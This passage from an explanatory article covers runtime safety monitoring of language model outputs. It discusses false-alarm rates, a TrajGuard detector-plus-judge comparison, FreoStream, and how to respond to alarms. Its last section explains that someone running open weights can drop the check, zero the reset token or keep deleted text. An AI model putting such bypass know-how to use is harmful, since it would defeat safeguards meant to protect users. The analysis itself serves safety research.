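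The interval also depends on what the model is doing. Deleting text doesn't undo an agent's actions, so for agents, a check just before an action would matter more than one every 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting the marker at that point.

As with the safety verdicts learned in pretraining, more checks mean more chances of a false alarm. When harmful responses are rare, even a low false-alarm rate per response can make most alarms wrong. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, and checking catches every harmful response but also flags 0.4% of harmless ones, only about one alarm in five is correct.

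A second check can remove many of the false alarms. In *TrajGuard*, the detector raises an alarm when a smoothed risk score stays high for three tokens in a row. The software then pauses while the model itself judges the text so far. Liu and colleagues compared this arrangement with each of its parts on Vicuna-7B, an older open model:

| Arrangement | Added false alarms, percentage points | Added time per response |
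|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18.4 | 0.8 ms |
| Judge alone, every 40 tokens | 1.0 | 750.2 ms |
| Detector, then judge | 1.0 | 189.9 ms |

The combined system was as precise as frequent judging and added about a quarter as much delay. *FreoStream* (2026) avoids the pause by running its second check while the model keeps writing, and blocks the response only if both checks flag it as unsafe. This is faster for harmless responses, but more harmful text may reach the user before the second check finishes.

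The best response to an alarm depends partly on how reliable the alarm is. Ending the response is reasonable when a mistake would be dangerous and alarms are usually right. If false alarms are common, deleting the last passage and letting the model try again does less damage, because the model can still finish a harmless response. But rewriting prevents harm only if the software hasn't yet shown the deleted passage to the user, who may otherwise have already read or copied it.

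### Who runs the software

All these methods work only while someone keeps the checking software running. A company that serves a model from its own computers can require a check on every response. Its customers usually can't add the classifier from Any-Depth Alignment, because it needs the model's hidden states. The trial continuation requires only the ability to insert the marker, but customers can no longer write into the responses of recent Claude models, so only Anthropic or a partner with similar access could run either version on those models.

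When a model's weights are public, the user controls the software that runs it and can leave the check out. Backtracking also depends on this software, even though the model learns it during training. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assume that attackers can't change the probability of the reset token, but someone running the model on their own computer can set that probability to zero, or keep the text that the software was supposed to delete.
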